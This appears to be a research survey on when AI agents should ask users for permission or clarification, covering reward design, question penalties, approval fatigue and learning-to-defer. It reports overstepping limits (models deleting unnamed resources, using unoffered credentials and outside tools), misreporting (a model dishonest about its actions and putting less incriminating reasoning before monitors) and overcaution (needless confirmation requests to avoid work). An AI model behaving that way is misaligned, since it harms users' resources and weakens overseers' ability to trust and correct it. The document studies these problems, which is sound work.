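OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 card that GPT-5.6 Sol goes beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. OpenAI gave each model the beginnings of coding sessions recorded inside the company and had it continue them with simulated tools. A monitoring model then read the reasoning and rated any misbehavior from 0 to 4. GPT-5.6 Sol more often reached level 3, which covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI saw a similar increase in real internal use, and no cases at level 4, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

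Reported cases include models deleting resources other than the ones the user had named and using credentials the user had not offered. In the first kind, the user had authorized a deletion, and the model treated that permission as covering other resources.

OpenAI attributes acting without approval to overeagerness and to reading instructions too permissively, as if actions were "allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". It suspects that the model's greater persistence at the highest reasoning effort also contributes, and it has seen stronger effects when standing instructions emphasize persistence. It does not name a training reward as the cause.

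GPT-5.6 Sol usually asks for confirmation when a written policy requires it. In computer-use tests, it scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for other actions that needed confirmation. OpenAI's products include this policy in their standing instructions. The coding results come from different tasks, but the contrast suggests that the model follows listed limits better than it infers unlisted ones.

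OpenAI also built an evaluation for the opposite error, in which agents avoid work by asking for confirmation when the task is clear and no policy requires it. The evaluation measures how well a monitor can detect this from the model's reasoning.

Agents also act without approval by accident. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in a handful of cases while running with full access and no sandbox. OpenAI called this an honest mistake, because the model was trying to change a temporary setting. An agent that doesn't know it is about to delete something has no reason to ask, but a harness that showed the user each command might have prevented the loss.

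Anthropic reported in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model sometimes took risky actions in coding and computer use without first asking for permission.

### How much training explains

The link between outcome rewards and unauthorized action is largely an inference. Agents are rewarded for finishing the task whether or not their steps were authorized, which could plausibly produce the persistence that OpenAI describes. But standing instructions that stress persistence strengthen the behavior without any retraining, and in Qu and colleagues' study, Sonnet 4.6's rate of unauthorized action ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the harness. Training may still determine how a model behaves when the harness leaves the decision to the model.

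OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) comes closer to naming training as a cause. It reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope, and describes alignment improvements ranging from the mix of pre-training data to grading during reinforcement learning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol. If better grading contributed, the earlier grading had presumably missed something. But OpenAI made several changes at once, so the result can't show how much the grading contributed.

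Some of the drop may also have occurred because the monitor had less evidence to detect. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI also warns that Astra's awareness of being tested limits what the alignment results show.

The improvement did not carry over to the next model. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Wall Street Journal, 28 September), Zeff (2026) reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had regressed in two areas. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

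GPT-6.1 Astra was also better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. GPT-5.6 likewise showed both more autonomy and more overreach, as one would expect if training for completion encouraged both. But GPT-6 Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 and overstepped less, so greater ability doesn't have to bring more unauthorized action. In Zeff's report, Jain identifies the regression but doesn't link it to a change in training.

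## What free, rewarded and penalized questions do to an agent

Giving an agent a simulated user to question during training can stop it from guessing or acting without permission, but it can also teach the agent to ask too much. When the simulated user answers every question, how often the agent learns to ask depends on how much reward it loses by asking. If it loses none, it has a reason to ask about almost everything.

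### The price of a question

Suppose a simulated user who knows the time zone joins the sales report task. A correct report still earns 1 and a wrong one 0, but the developer subtracts a penalty c for each question. An error loses 1 and a question loses c. By the earlier threshold rule, the agent should ask when its chance of being right without asking is below 1 − c. The table shows whether asking or guessing earns more.

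| Penalty per question | Reward for asking | Guess is right 70% of the time | Guess is right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Ask | Ask |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Ask | Guess |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Guess | Guess |

If questions are free, the agent does best by asking unless it is certain. With a penalty of 0.1 for asking, it does best by asking only when it is less than 90% confident, which suits the company in the example. A penalty of 0.5 lowers that threshold to 50%, so the agent guesses the time zone even though 30% of its reports will be wrong.

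The incentive to ask needless questions is weak at first. When the guess is right 99% of the time, a free question raises the average reward by only 0.01, compared with 0.3 when the guess is right 70% of the time. A free question about something that makes no difference to the report doesn't change the reward at all, so training would leave such questions about as common as before. Even a small penalty acts faster. With a penalty of 0.1, asking when the guess is right 99% of the time lowers the average reward by 0.09, nine times the gain from asking when questions are free.

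A bonus for asking removes the threshold. If each question earns 0.05, an agent that is certain of the time zone gets 1 for a correct report and 1.05 if it asks a question first. A second question earns another 0.05, so the best strategy is to keep asking until the conversation reaches its turn limit. A bonus is safer if it goes only to questions that target a real gap, as in Scale AI's training on HiL-Bench tasks.

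The right penalty also depends on how often the user can answer. If a question gets a useful reply with probability a, and the agent otherwise falls back on its guess, it should ask only when its confidence is below 1 − c/a. With c at 0.1 and a manager who can answer half the time, that threshold is 80%. An agent trained with a simulated user who could always answer would keep the 90% threshold, and would ask this manager unnecessary questions whenever its confidence was between 80% and 90%.

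### A reward that favors acting alone

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, publish a complete reward for asking and acting. Their agent is a simulated household robot that helps the same people over several days. Each hour it sees part of what a person is doing, and either helps at once or asks first, about the person's overall aim or about the specific help required. The reward has four cases:

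| | The robot needs to ask | The robot doesn't need to ask |
|---|---|---|
| It asks | 1 − c | −c |
| It acts without asking | −1 | 1 |

The robot needs to ask if it would otherwise get the task wrong. Let q be the chance of this. The average reward for asking is

q × (1 − c) + (1 − q) × (−c) = q − c,

and the average reward for acting is

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q.

Asking is better when q − c > 1 − 2q, or

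q > (1 + c)/3.

Even when a question is free, the robot should ask only if there is more than a one-in-three chance that it needs to. A penalty of 0.1 raises that threshold to 37%, and a penalty of 0.5 raises it to 50%.

When the robot asks a needless question, it loses both the penalty c and the 1 it would have earned by acting, so it earns −c. An agent that asks needlessly in the sales report task still produces a correct report and earns 1 − c.

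An agent trained on the sales report with this reward would guess the time zone, because its guess is wrong 30% of the time, which is below the break-even point even if questions are free. The company wants the agent to ask whenever the chance of error is above 10%. Setting (1 + c)/3 = 0.1 gives c = −0.7, which is a large bonus for every question. A larger penalty for wrong actions would be a more natural correction. If a wrong action scores −W instead of −1, the break-even chance of error is (1 + c)/(2 + W), which is 10% when c is 0.1 and W is 9.

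In the experiments, the robot trained with this reward often asked many questions in the early days and fewer as it learned about the people it was helping. It reached high task accuracy while asking less often than a version that relied on a prompt with two worked examples. These results don't show the effect of the reward alone, because He and colleagues also limited the number of questions per day.

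Their summary score for comparing methods is accuracy divided by one plus the number of questions per step. This also penalizes questions heavily. An agent that always guesses the time zone would score 70%, while one that always asks would be right every time but score 50%. In general, asking one more question per step raises the score only if it increases accuracy by more than the current score.

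### How Beam's questions spread

Reflection's experience with Beam shows that an agent can carry a habit of asking questions into tasks that don't call for it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a set of tool-use tasks, 59% of which included a simulated user. This user was either a scripted character or a model that disclosed details when asked, and the exchanges averaged about 13 turns and 30 tool calls. A task earned 1 if the agent met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so the score could not include a small deduction for each question.

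In some of these tasks, the user left out information at the start, so the agent had to ask follow-up questions. After training on them, the agent also asked unnecessary questions in other conversations. Reflection doesn't establish why. One plausible explanation is that asking questions in general was easier to learn than asking only when information is missing, and the tasks that required questions couldn't teach the difference.

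Reflection responded by changing a different reward, the one for helpfulness in conversation. For that reward, a judge model compares Beam's reply with a fixed reply from another model and gives a score from 0 to 1. Reflection added two graders. One penalizes unnecessary content, such as needless follow-up questions and self-validation. The other penalizes withholding content, for example by asking for clarification instead of answering, or by refusing without good reason.

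Each grader produces a factor that multiplies the judge's score, so a good reply loses more points than a poor one. If a needless question carried a factor of 0.8, a reply worth 1 would lose 0.2 and a reply worth 0.25 would lose 0.05. Reflection set the weight of each type of flag according to its precision, the share of flagged replies that human labelers agreed deserved the flag. This limits the damage from an unreliable flag but doesn't eliminate it, because at a precision of 80%, one in five flagged replies didn't deserve the flag.

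Reflection reports that the penalties reduced follow-up questions and clarifications, but it gives no figures for the reduction and doesn't report how many of the lost questions were useful. If an agent went from asking 100 questions, 60 of them needless, to asking 50, it might have dropped 50 needless questions and kept every useful one, or it might have dropped half of each kind.

The training may have discouraged useful questions. The helpfulness training cut off every conversation after the user's first message, so the second grader, like single-turn raters, judged clarifying questions without seeing them answered. The tool-use tasks still rewarded questions, which may have protected useful ones there. To show what happened elsewhere, Reflection would need ordinary conversations in which some requests lack important information and others don't.

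Reflection also tried to keep the habit out of the examples Beam imitated by cutting off simulated conversations at the first follow-up message that a judge considered unnecessary.

### Removing the cost of asking

*Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, October 2026) measures more directly what happens when questions become free. It studies web agents that help the same simulated user with a series of tasks, such as booking flights and restaurants. The agent starts with information on about half of the user's preferences. A program estimates how much learning each missing preference would improve future tasks, subtracts the user's effort in answering and loss of privacy, and has the agent ask if the result is positive.

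Over ten tasks, the agent asked each user an average of 3.7 questions. When the researchers removed the cost of asking from the calculation, it asked 1.79 times as many. The user's total benefit from the tasks rose by 0.070, but the net benefit after subtracting the cost of the questions fell by 0.257. Each extra question therefore added about 0.02 in benefit and about 0.11 in cost.

An agent that asked about everything averaged 13.5 questions per user, and 73% of them had no effect on any task. Its net result was 4.9, worse than the 6.3 for an agent that asked nothing and the 6.8 for the one that weighed whether each question was worth asking.

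This agent followed a fixed rule rather than a trained policy, and both the users and the penalties for asking were artificial. The experiment therefore shows how many more questions seem worthwhile when asking carries no penalty, but not how quickly reinforcement learning would train an agent to ask them.

Another reason from the study not to penalize questions too heavily is that one answer can serve many tasks. Suppose the sales agent's guess about the time zone is right 95% of the time and the penalty for asking is 0.1. For a single report, asking gains 0.05 on average, which is less than the penalty, so the agent should guess. But the report is daily, and if the agent remembers the answer, the total gain exceeds the penalty by the third report. Training that treats each report as a separate task would teach the agent never to ask.

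Wang, Zeng and colleagues found that, over 20 tasks, preferences of this kind made up 34% of the missing preferences worth asking about within the agent's budget. An agent that considered only the current task learned 5% of these preferences, while the one that looked ahead learned 80%. But an ideal planner that knew the future learned only 45%, so looking ahead also led the agent to ask too much.

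### What too many requests do to attention

Approval requests are especially easy to overuse because people can answer them without thinking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands that a careful reviewer would approve too, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness.

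Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is stronger evidence. According to the website Hyrax, people blocked only 143 of 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A model that reviewed the same commands blocked 89%. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, so people aren't equally careless about everything. Anthropic used the comparison to justify making automatic review the default, so it had an interest in the outcome.

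Asking loses most of its value when the owner approves requests reflexively. In the earlier backup example, a reliable veto was worth 2. If the owner catches only 13.6% of harmful requests, the veto is worth 0.27, and at 5% it is worth 0.1. Each needless request that wears down the owner's attention makes the necessary ones less useful.

Other studies suggest that people see the prompts as an obstacle. In a small study of permission systems, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80, the action went through automatically, for instance because the user had turned off prompts rather than answer hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt didn't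 give enough information, such as when it showed a command that runs a setup script but not what the script would do.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A developer who used approval records as training labels would see that users approved 97% of requests, and might conclude that an agent needs to ask only 3% of the time. Under almost any reward, that would teach the agent to stop asking. But some of those approvals would have come from people who had stopped reading the requests because there were too many.

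### Satisfied users check less

Clarifying questions take more thought to answer than approval requests, and people often like them. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested how such questions affect what people do with the answer they receive. In the experiment, 180 participants each considered three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Half received a recommendation immediately. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, then received a recommendation that followed those preferences.

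Every decision came with three firm requirements. For each participant, one recommendation met all three, and the other two each broke one. The researchers had prepared the text in advance, so the questions did not change the number of errors.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
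| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty recommendations in which the participant named the error | 38% | 30% |

People who had answered questions accepted more of the correct recommendations, which is a benefit and probably came partly from the better match with their preferences. But they also accepted more of the faulty ones. The difference in how often they named the error was too small to rule out chance.

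Participants were most likely to miss errors in the part of the decision that a question had covered. They accepted 60% of recommendations with an error there, compared with 43% when the error was in the part no question had addressed. For example, someone might say they wanted to install the lock themselves, and the assistant would recommend one they could install but that took two weeks to arrive when the deadline was one week. A manager who has just answered a question about the time zone might also not notice that the report leaves out online sales.

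Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Answering a question may make people feel that the matter is settled, or a recommendation that reflects their own choice may look more carefully considered. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and its participants faced no consequences from accepting the recommendations.

In real use, a good question should also prevent some errors. If people accept 52% of faulty answers after a question and 39% without one, a question has to cut the error rate by more than a quarter for people to accept fewer errors overall. A question about missing information could easily do this. A needless question would make the user more satisfied and less careful without preventing any errors.

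Raters who see only a question may mark it down, but users who answer one and then see a tailored result may give a higher rating even when the result is wrong. Training on those users' ratings could therefore reward an agent for asking, even when its result is wrong. Only 17% of participants who answered the questions said that doing so took extra effort, so when there are only a couple of questions, the effort users notice may not lower their ratings enough to cancel out this reward.

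### Penalties and caps

A developer who wants an agent to ask fewer questions can penalize each question or cap the number. Under a penalty, the agent still benefits from asking any question whose value exceeds the penalty. Under a cap, the first few questions are free and the rest are forbidden, so an agent with three free questions may use all of them on a task that needs none.

Penalties can fail when a task has several gaps. Suppose the sales report has four, each guess is right 70% of the time, and the report earns 1 only if all four details are correct. The average reward depends on the number of questions as follows:

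| Questions asked | Chance that the report is correct | Reward with a penalty of 0.1 | Reward with a penalty of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 34% | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Asking all four questions is best with either penalty. But with a penalty of 0.15, an agent that usually guesses everything would earn less reward when it tried one or two questions. Training could teach the agent not to ask before it discovered that asking all four earns a higher reward. A cap avoids this because each question it allows raises the reward, but a cap of two would limit the agent to a 49% chance of success.

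*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested caps on the number of questions an agent could ask. The tests, run in October 2026, used eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.6 and Llama 3.3, on 382 customer service tasks involving shops, airlines, telephone service and online shopping. Simulated users began with a general goal and gave details only when asked. The cap applied to questions the agent chose to ask, but not to exchanges that company rules required, such as checking the customer's identity. Agents knew their limit, and the software blocked questions beyond it.

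Without a cap, the agents asked 2.8 questions per conversation and earned an average task reward of 49.4 out of 100. The table compares three caps with unlimited asking. Attention cost is the researchers' estimate of the burden on the user.

| Cap | Attention cost saved | Reward lost, in points | Total reward kept | Benefit of asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 7.1 | 86% | 49% |
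| 2 questions | 52% | 4.0 | 92% | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 2.8 | 94% | 80% |

Agents that asked nothing already earned about 35 points, so the total reward kept under a cap makes caps look better than they are. Unlimited questions added about 14 points, and a cap of one question removed half of that gain. But questions beyond the third added only 1.8 points per unit of user attention, compared with an average of 3.5 for all questions. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a cap is worthwhile for users who would give up more than about two points of reward to save one unit of attention.

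Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the attention their questions took by only 16% and lowered the reward by 2.4 points. A cap controlled the number of questions much more reliably. But these models had not been trained under a cap or a penalty, so the study shows only how a limit affects an already trained agent, not whether training with a limit would teach an agent to save its questions for the most important gaps.

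The best limit depended on how well a model asked questions. On the telephone service tasks without a cap, GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 questions per conversation and scored 31.9 points higher than when it asked none, a gain of about 20 points per question. GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points, or about 1 point per question. A penalty of 0.1 (10 points) per question would be well below the average gain from Astra's questions but above the gain from GPT-4.1's. In training, the same penalty could therefore encourage Astra to keep asking and teach GPT-4.1 to stop, even if asking better questions would have helped GPT-4.1.

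Caps also worked less well on research tasks, where the simulated user held between 2 and 20 clues and revealed one per question. Limits of one to eight questions reduced the demand on the user's attention by only 16% and lowered reward by 3.1 points. If each unit of attention is weighted at three points of reward, as in the researchers' illustration, the caps made users no better off.

### Why counting questions is not enough

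A penalty per question and a cap on the number of questions both treat all questions alike. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent asks a customer to confirm the only order on the account, while another proposes a replacement product that only the customer can approve. Each counts as one question, although the first agent could have found the answer itself.

Zhang and colleagues therefore count each question as using one unit of attention, and add up to one more unit if it is hard to read and up to another if it isn't worth asking. A judge model scores both. The score for whether a question is worth asking depends on whether the answer is missing from the conversation, whether the agent's tools could find it, whether the task requires it and whether the user can give it. The judge's input excludes the reply and the outcome, so a sensible question keeps its score even if the answer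 turns out not to matter.

To check the measure, two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they found the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring 75% of the time. The score for whether questions were worth asking predicted their choices almost as well alone, at 74%, while the number of words in the questions predicted them little better than chance. When the numbers of questions differed, the annotators found the conversation with more questions more tiring overall only 62.5% of the time. People apparently mind a pointless question more than a long one, but two annotators reading transcripts are limited evidence about users in the middle of a task.

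To help the agent choose which questions to drop under a cap, the researchers added a review step in which the model checks each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers and the facts it has found. Under the same caps, this step cut attention cost by a further 13% with little loss of reward. It removed 20% of the questions that the judge rated least valuable and only 5% of those rated most valuable. Without the record, the review removed good and bad questions alike, and the agent earned less reward at the same attention cost.

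Even a measure of question quality doesn't count the questions an agent never asks. The online shopping tasks had an average of 7.1 hidden requirements, such as a size or a price limit, and agents with unlimited questions discovered only 31% of them. The review step made discovery slightly worse because it treated options on a product page as the shopper's known preferences and blocked questions about them. When the researchers required evidence for each block, the agents recovered about half of the lost requirements, and the reward rose by 5.2 points on the three models tested.

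## Learning-to-defer methods

Penalties and caps limit how many questions an agent asks, but the agent still has to choose which ones to ask. Learning to defer trains that choice directly. A system learns which cases to handle itself and which to pass to an expert, using examples that record how well the system and the expert each did. Most of the theory is about classifiers, which pick one answer from a fixed list, and only part of it applies to agents.

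### From rejecting to deferring

The idea of deferring began with machines that read printed characters. In 1970, Chow showed that such a machine should refuse to name a character whenever the probability that its best answer is right falls below a threshold. The same threshold applies to an agent that can ask an infallible person.

Researchers call the refusal a reject option. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to use it. The first is novelty, which means the case is unlike anything in the training data. The second is ambiguity, which can arise when cases that look identical to the machine have different right answers. More training data doesn't help in that situation, because the machine lacks the detail that separates the cases. The sales report is ambiguous in this sense, since two managers can write the same request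 and want different time zones.

Chow's rule requires the true probabilities, which a machine rarely has. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities are far off. The rule also penalizes every refusal equally, regardless of who handles the case afterwards.

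In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the fixed penalty for rejecting a case with the expert's own errors and called the result learning to defer. They describe a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. With a reject option, it would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should make the diagnosis itself. They prove that learning to defer reduces to the reject option when the expert does equally well on every case.

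### The joint loss and its rule

A loss is the number that training tries to make small. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define one for the model and the expert together. Let r be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it acts, let c be the cost of consulting the expert, and let square brackets equal 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The joint loss is the average over all cases of

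(1 − r) × [model is wrong] + r × ([expert is wrong] + c).

If the model is right with probability p_m on a given case, acting costs 1 − p_m on average. If the expert is right with probability p_e, deferring costs 1 − p_e + c. Deferring is therefore better when

p_e − c > p_m.

In the sales report example, the penalty for asking a question is a tenth of the penalty for an error, so c is 0.1, and the agent's guess is right 70% of the time. The agent should ask a manager who is right 95% of the time, because 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85, which is more than 0.7. If the manager is new and right 75% of the time, the manager is still more accurate than the agent, but the agent should guess because 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65, which is less than 0.7.

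Both probabilities vary from case to case. The same manager may be right 95% of the time about time zones and 60% of the time about database settings, so the agent should ask about time zones but not database settings. A method can also weight the expert's errors differently from the model's. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the cost of deferring as α × [expert is wrong] + β, where β is a fixed penalty for each query.

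### A substitute that training can use

Training improves a model through many tiny adjustments, each meant to lower the loss. The joint loss counts errors, and a tiny adjustment usually changes no decisions, so the count stays the same and doesn't show which adjustments would help. Developers therefore train on a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss.

Mozannar and Sontag's substitute needs only one addition to an ordinary classifier, an extra output that means "defer". The classifier gives each output a share, the shares add up to 1, and the output with the largest share wins. The loss on one training example is

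−log(share of the right answer) − [expert is right] × log(share of "defer").

When the expert is wrong, the second term is zero and the model is trained only to give the right answer. When the expert is right, the second term also trains it to defer, and raising the share of "defer" lowers the share left for the answers. The loss is lowest when each answer's share is its probability of being right divided by 1 + p_e and the share of "defer" is p_e/(1 + p_e), where p_e is the probability that the expert is right. For the agent at 0.7 and the manager at 0.95, the agent's answer gets a share of 0.36 and "defer" gets 0.49, so the system defers.

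This version leaves out the penalty for asking, so it would also defer to the manager who is right 75% of the time, because deferring scores 0.43 and the agent's best answer scores 0.40. Mozannar and Sontag's general version weights each output by how much smaller its penalty is than the worst option's. If the penalty for asking, c, is 0.1, the average weights are 0.725 for the agent's best answer and 0.675 for deferring to that manager, so the agent acts.

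Both versions are consistent, which means that a model that minimizes the substitute loss also makes the best decisions under the original loss. The proof assumes that the model can be any function and that the loss is averaged over every possible case, but a real model has a limited form and limited data. *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) lists poor solutions from consistent losses among the field's open problems.

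Models' limited capacity is also the reason to train them to answer and to defer at the same time. A simpler method trains the model only to answer, then estimates its confidence and the expert's, and lets the more confident of the two decide. This method is consistent too, but Mozannar and Sontag show that it can fail when the model can't learn the whole task.

Suppose 60% of the records come from American stores and 40% from foreign ones. The manager is always right about the American records and right half the time about the foreign ones. A small model can learn either group to 95% accuracy, but then has to guess on the other and is right half the time. Trained alone, it learns the larger American group and does best to act on every record, with an average loss of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.23. Trained jointly, it learns the foreign records and defers the American ones to the manager.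 With a penalty of 0.1 per deferral, its average loss is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.08. A large language model that can learn both groups would gain less from joint training.

### What changes for agents

A classifier's mistake on one case doesn't affect the next, but an agent makes its decisions in sequence. If it is right at 95% of steps and the steps are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. An early mistake also changes what the agent sees later, so a question near the start may prevent much more than the single error that the joint loss counts.

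The standard theory also assumes that the expert answers immediately. Wang and colleagues model agents that share a busy person and show how much waiting can change the best policy. Montreuil points out that most methods assume a fixed set of experts, while doctors, for example, may be available only at certain times.

The training data is probably the largest obstacle. The joint loss requires the expert's answer to every training case, including those the model will later handle alone. A company has a manager's answers only to the questions that somebody asked, and those questions are unlikely to be typical. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since experts tend to make similar mistakes. That could work for diagnosing melanomas, but other managers' answers are little help in predicting which time zone a particular manager wants. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer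 with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method for training with missing expert answers.

### ReDAct and deferral to a stronger model

Much recent work avoids the shortage of human answers by using another language model as the expert. For example, *Optimal Query Allocation in Extractive QA with LLMs* (Montreuil, Heng and colleagues, 2026) uses learning to defer to route questions among models of different ability and cost.

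*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) applies deferral at each step of an agent's work. A small, cheap model reasons about the situation and then picks an action. The system measures the model's uncertainty using the probabilities the model gave to the words of that action. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, a large model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead. The system uses 100 practice tasks to set the threshold, with a target of five calls to the large model per task on average. Unlike the methods above, ReDAct doesn't train either model to defer.

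Uncertainty about the action distinguished unhelpful steps from helpful ones better than uncertainty in the reasoning did. Across 2,411 steps that GPT-5.2 had labeled as helpful or unhelpful, perplexity, the method's preferred measure, was higher for an unhelpful step than for a helpful one 68% of the time when computed on the action and 62% when computed on the reasoning. Chance is 50%, so even the better signal is weak.

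The main test used 400 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, with at most 50 steps each. The table shows the results for Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one.

| Setup | Tasks completed | Calls to GPT-5.2 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | 0 | $9.22 |
| Deferral at random steps | 77.0% | 1,487 | $14.15 |
| Deferral when uncertain | 80.8% | 1,447 | $16.25 |
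| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | 9,898 | $45.21 |

Deferral matched GPT-5.2 with about 15% of the calls and 36% of the cost. But random deferral gave 8.7 of the 12.5 points of improvement, so most of the benefit came from using a better model on some steps rather than from choosing the right steps. In MiniGrid, a simulation in which the agent must find a key and open a door, deferral raised success from 85.5% to 95.0%, compared with 93.0% for random deferral and 99.0% for GPT-5.2 alone.

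In ALFWorld, most calls came late in the task. Piatrashyn and colleagues attribute this to the small model growing more uncertain as it goes further down a bad path. A late call can still rescue the task, but an earlier one might have kept the model off that path.

Replacing the large model with a person would be impractical. Calls to GPT-5.2 cost about 0.6 cents each, while a person who took one minute to answer each of the 1,447 calls would spend about 24 hours on 400 small household tasks. However, a stronger model has only the same information as the weaker one. It may be better at finding the time zone in an old record, but if no record contains it, only the manager can supply it. A stronger model also cannot give permission to delete the manager's backups.

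Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, combine both kinds of deferral. A small model answers first, and a large model takes over if the small one's confidence is too low. If the system is too unsure how far to trust an answer, it passes the question to a person. The thresholds minimize

chance of an error without deferral to a person + λ_c × computing cost + λ_a × chance of deferral to a person,

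where the two weights λ_c and λ_a set the price of computing and of the person's attention. The system adjusts the thresholds as people's answers come in, and assumes that those answers are right. On science and medical exam questions, according to the conference version, *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making*, the cascade was more accurate than single models in most cases and cost less.

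Deferring to a stronger model makes sense for exam questions, because they contain everything needed to answer them. The sales report is harder for a cascade. The small model may defer because nobody specified a time zone, but the large model may then confidently choose one instead of asking the manager.

### Controlling how often an agent misses useful help

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, start from what help would change instead of how confident the agent is. They use "support" for anything the agent can consult, such as a person, a database or a stronger model. The agent keeps the final decision, whereas in learning to defer the expert's answer replaces the model's. Missed support occurs when the agent acts alone although support would have materially improved its output. The aim is to seek support as rarely as possible while keeping

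P(agent acts alone | support would have helped) ≤ ε,

where ε is the share of such cases that the user is willing to miss.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy is to seek support when the chance that it will help is above a threshold. A company that knows its costs can calculate that threshold, which is 10% for the sales report. Choosing ε helps a company that can't price errors but can say how many missed chances it would tolerate.

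Nobody knows in advance how likely support is to help, so the algorithm learns this during use. A separate scoring program estimates the likelihood for each case. The agent always seeks support when the score is above the current threshold. It also seeks support in occasional, randomly chosen cases below the threshold, because only a supported answer can show whether support helps.

The threshold moves only when support helps. Suppose the target miss rate is 30%, the agent seeks support in 10% of low-scoring cases, and the step size is 0.01. Each time support helps in a high-scoring case, the threshold rises by 0.003, so the agent asks slightly less. Each time it helps in a low-scoring case, the threshold falls by 0.06. The second adjustment is much larger because each low-scoring case in which the agent seeks support represents about ten such cases.

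This procedure keeps the miss rate near the target however good or bad the scores are. Better scores only reduce the number of questions. The proof makes no assumptions about the kinds of cases that arrive, but it allows a wide margin. With 10% random checks, a step size of 0.05 and 95% certainty, the miss rate could still exceed its target by about 20 percentage points after 10,000 cases in which support would have helped, which is more useful questions than most people will ever answer. In the experiments, the miss rate settled near the target in all 12 combinations of three models and four tasks.

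Those experiments used Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, all well behind current models. The tasks were medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and competition mathematics. Support came from recorded examination results, database queries, details of the simulated house and hints from a stronger model, rather than from people.

Each model first decided for itself when to seek support. A model that sought support at random in 40% of cases would catch about 40% of the cases where support would have helped, so a model with good judgment has to catch more than that while asking equally often. The table gives five of the 12 combinations.

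| Model and task | Support would have helped | Model sought support | Helpful cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, diagnosis | 34.1% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, mathematics | 16.8% | 28.4% | 28.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, diagnosis | 10.6% | 23.4% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, diagnosis | 20.3% | 54.0% | 72.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, mathematics | 4.2% | 65.4% | 85.7% |

The first two combinations were no better than chance. Gemini did better in mathematics, but it asked for support on almost two thirds of the problems, though support would have helped with only one in 24.

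With the target set to each model's own miss rate, the algorithm sought support less often than the model did in all 12 combinations, using scores learned from the text of each case. Using the model's stated confidence as the score was unreliable, and in some combinations it made the agent seek support more often than it had on its own.

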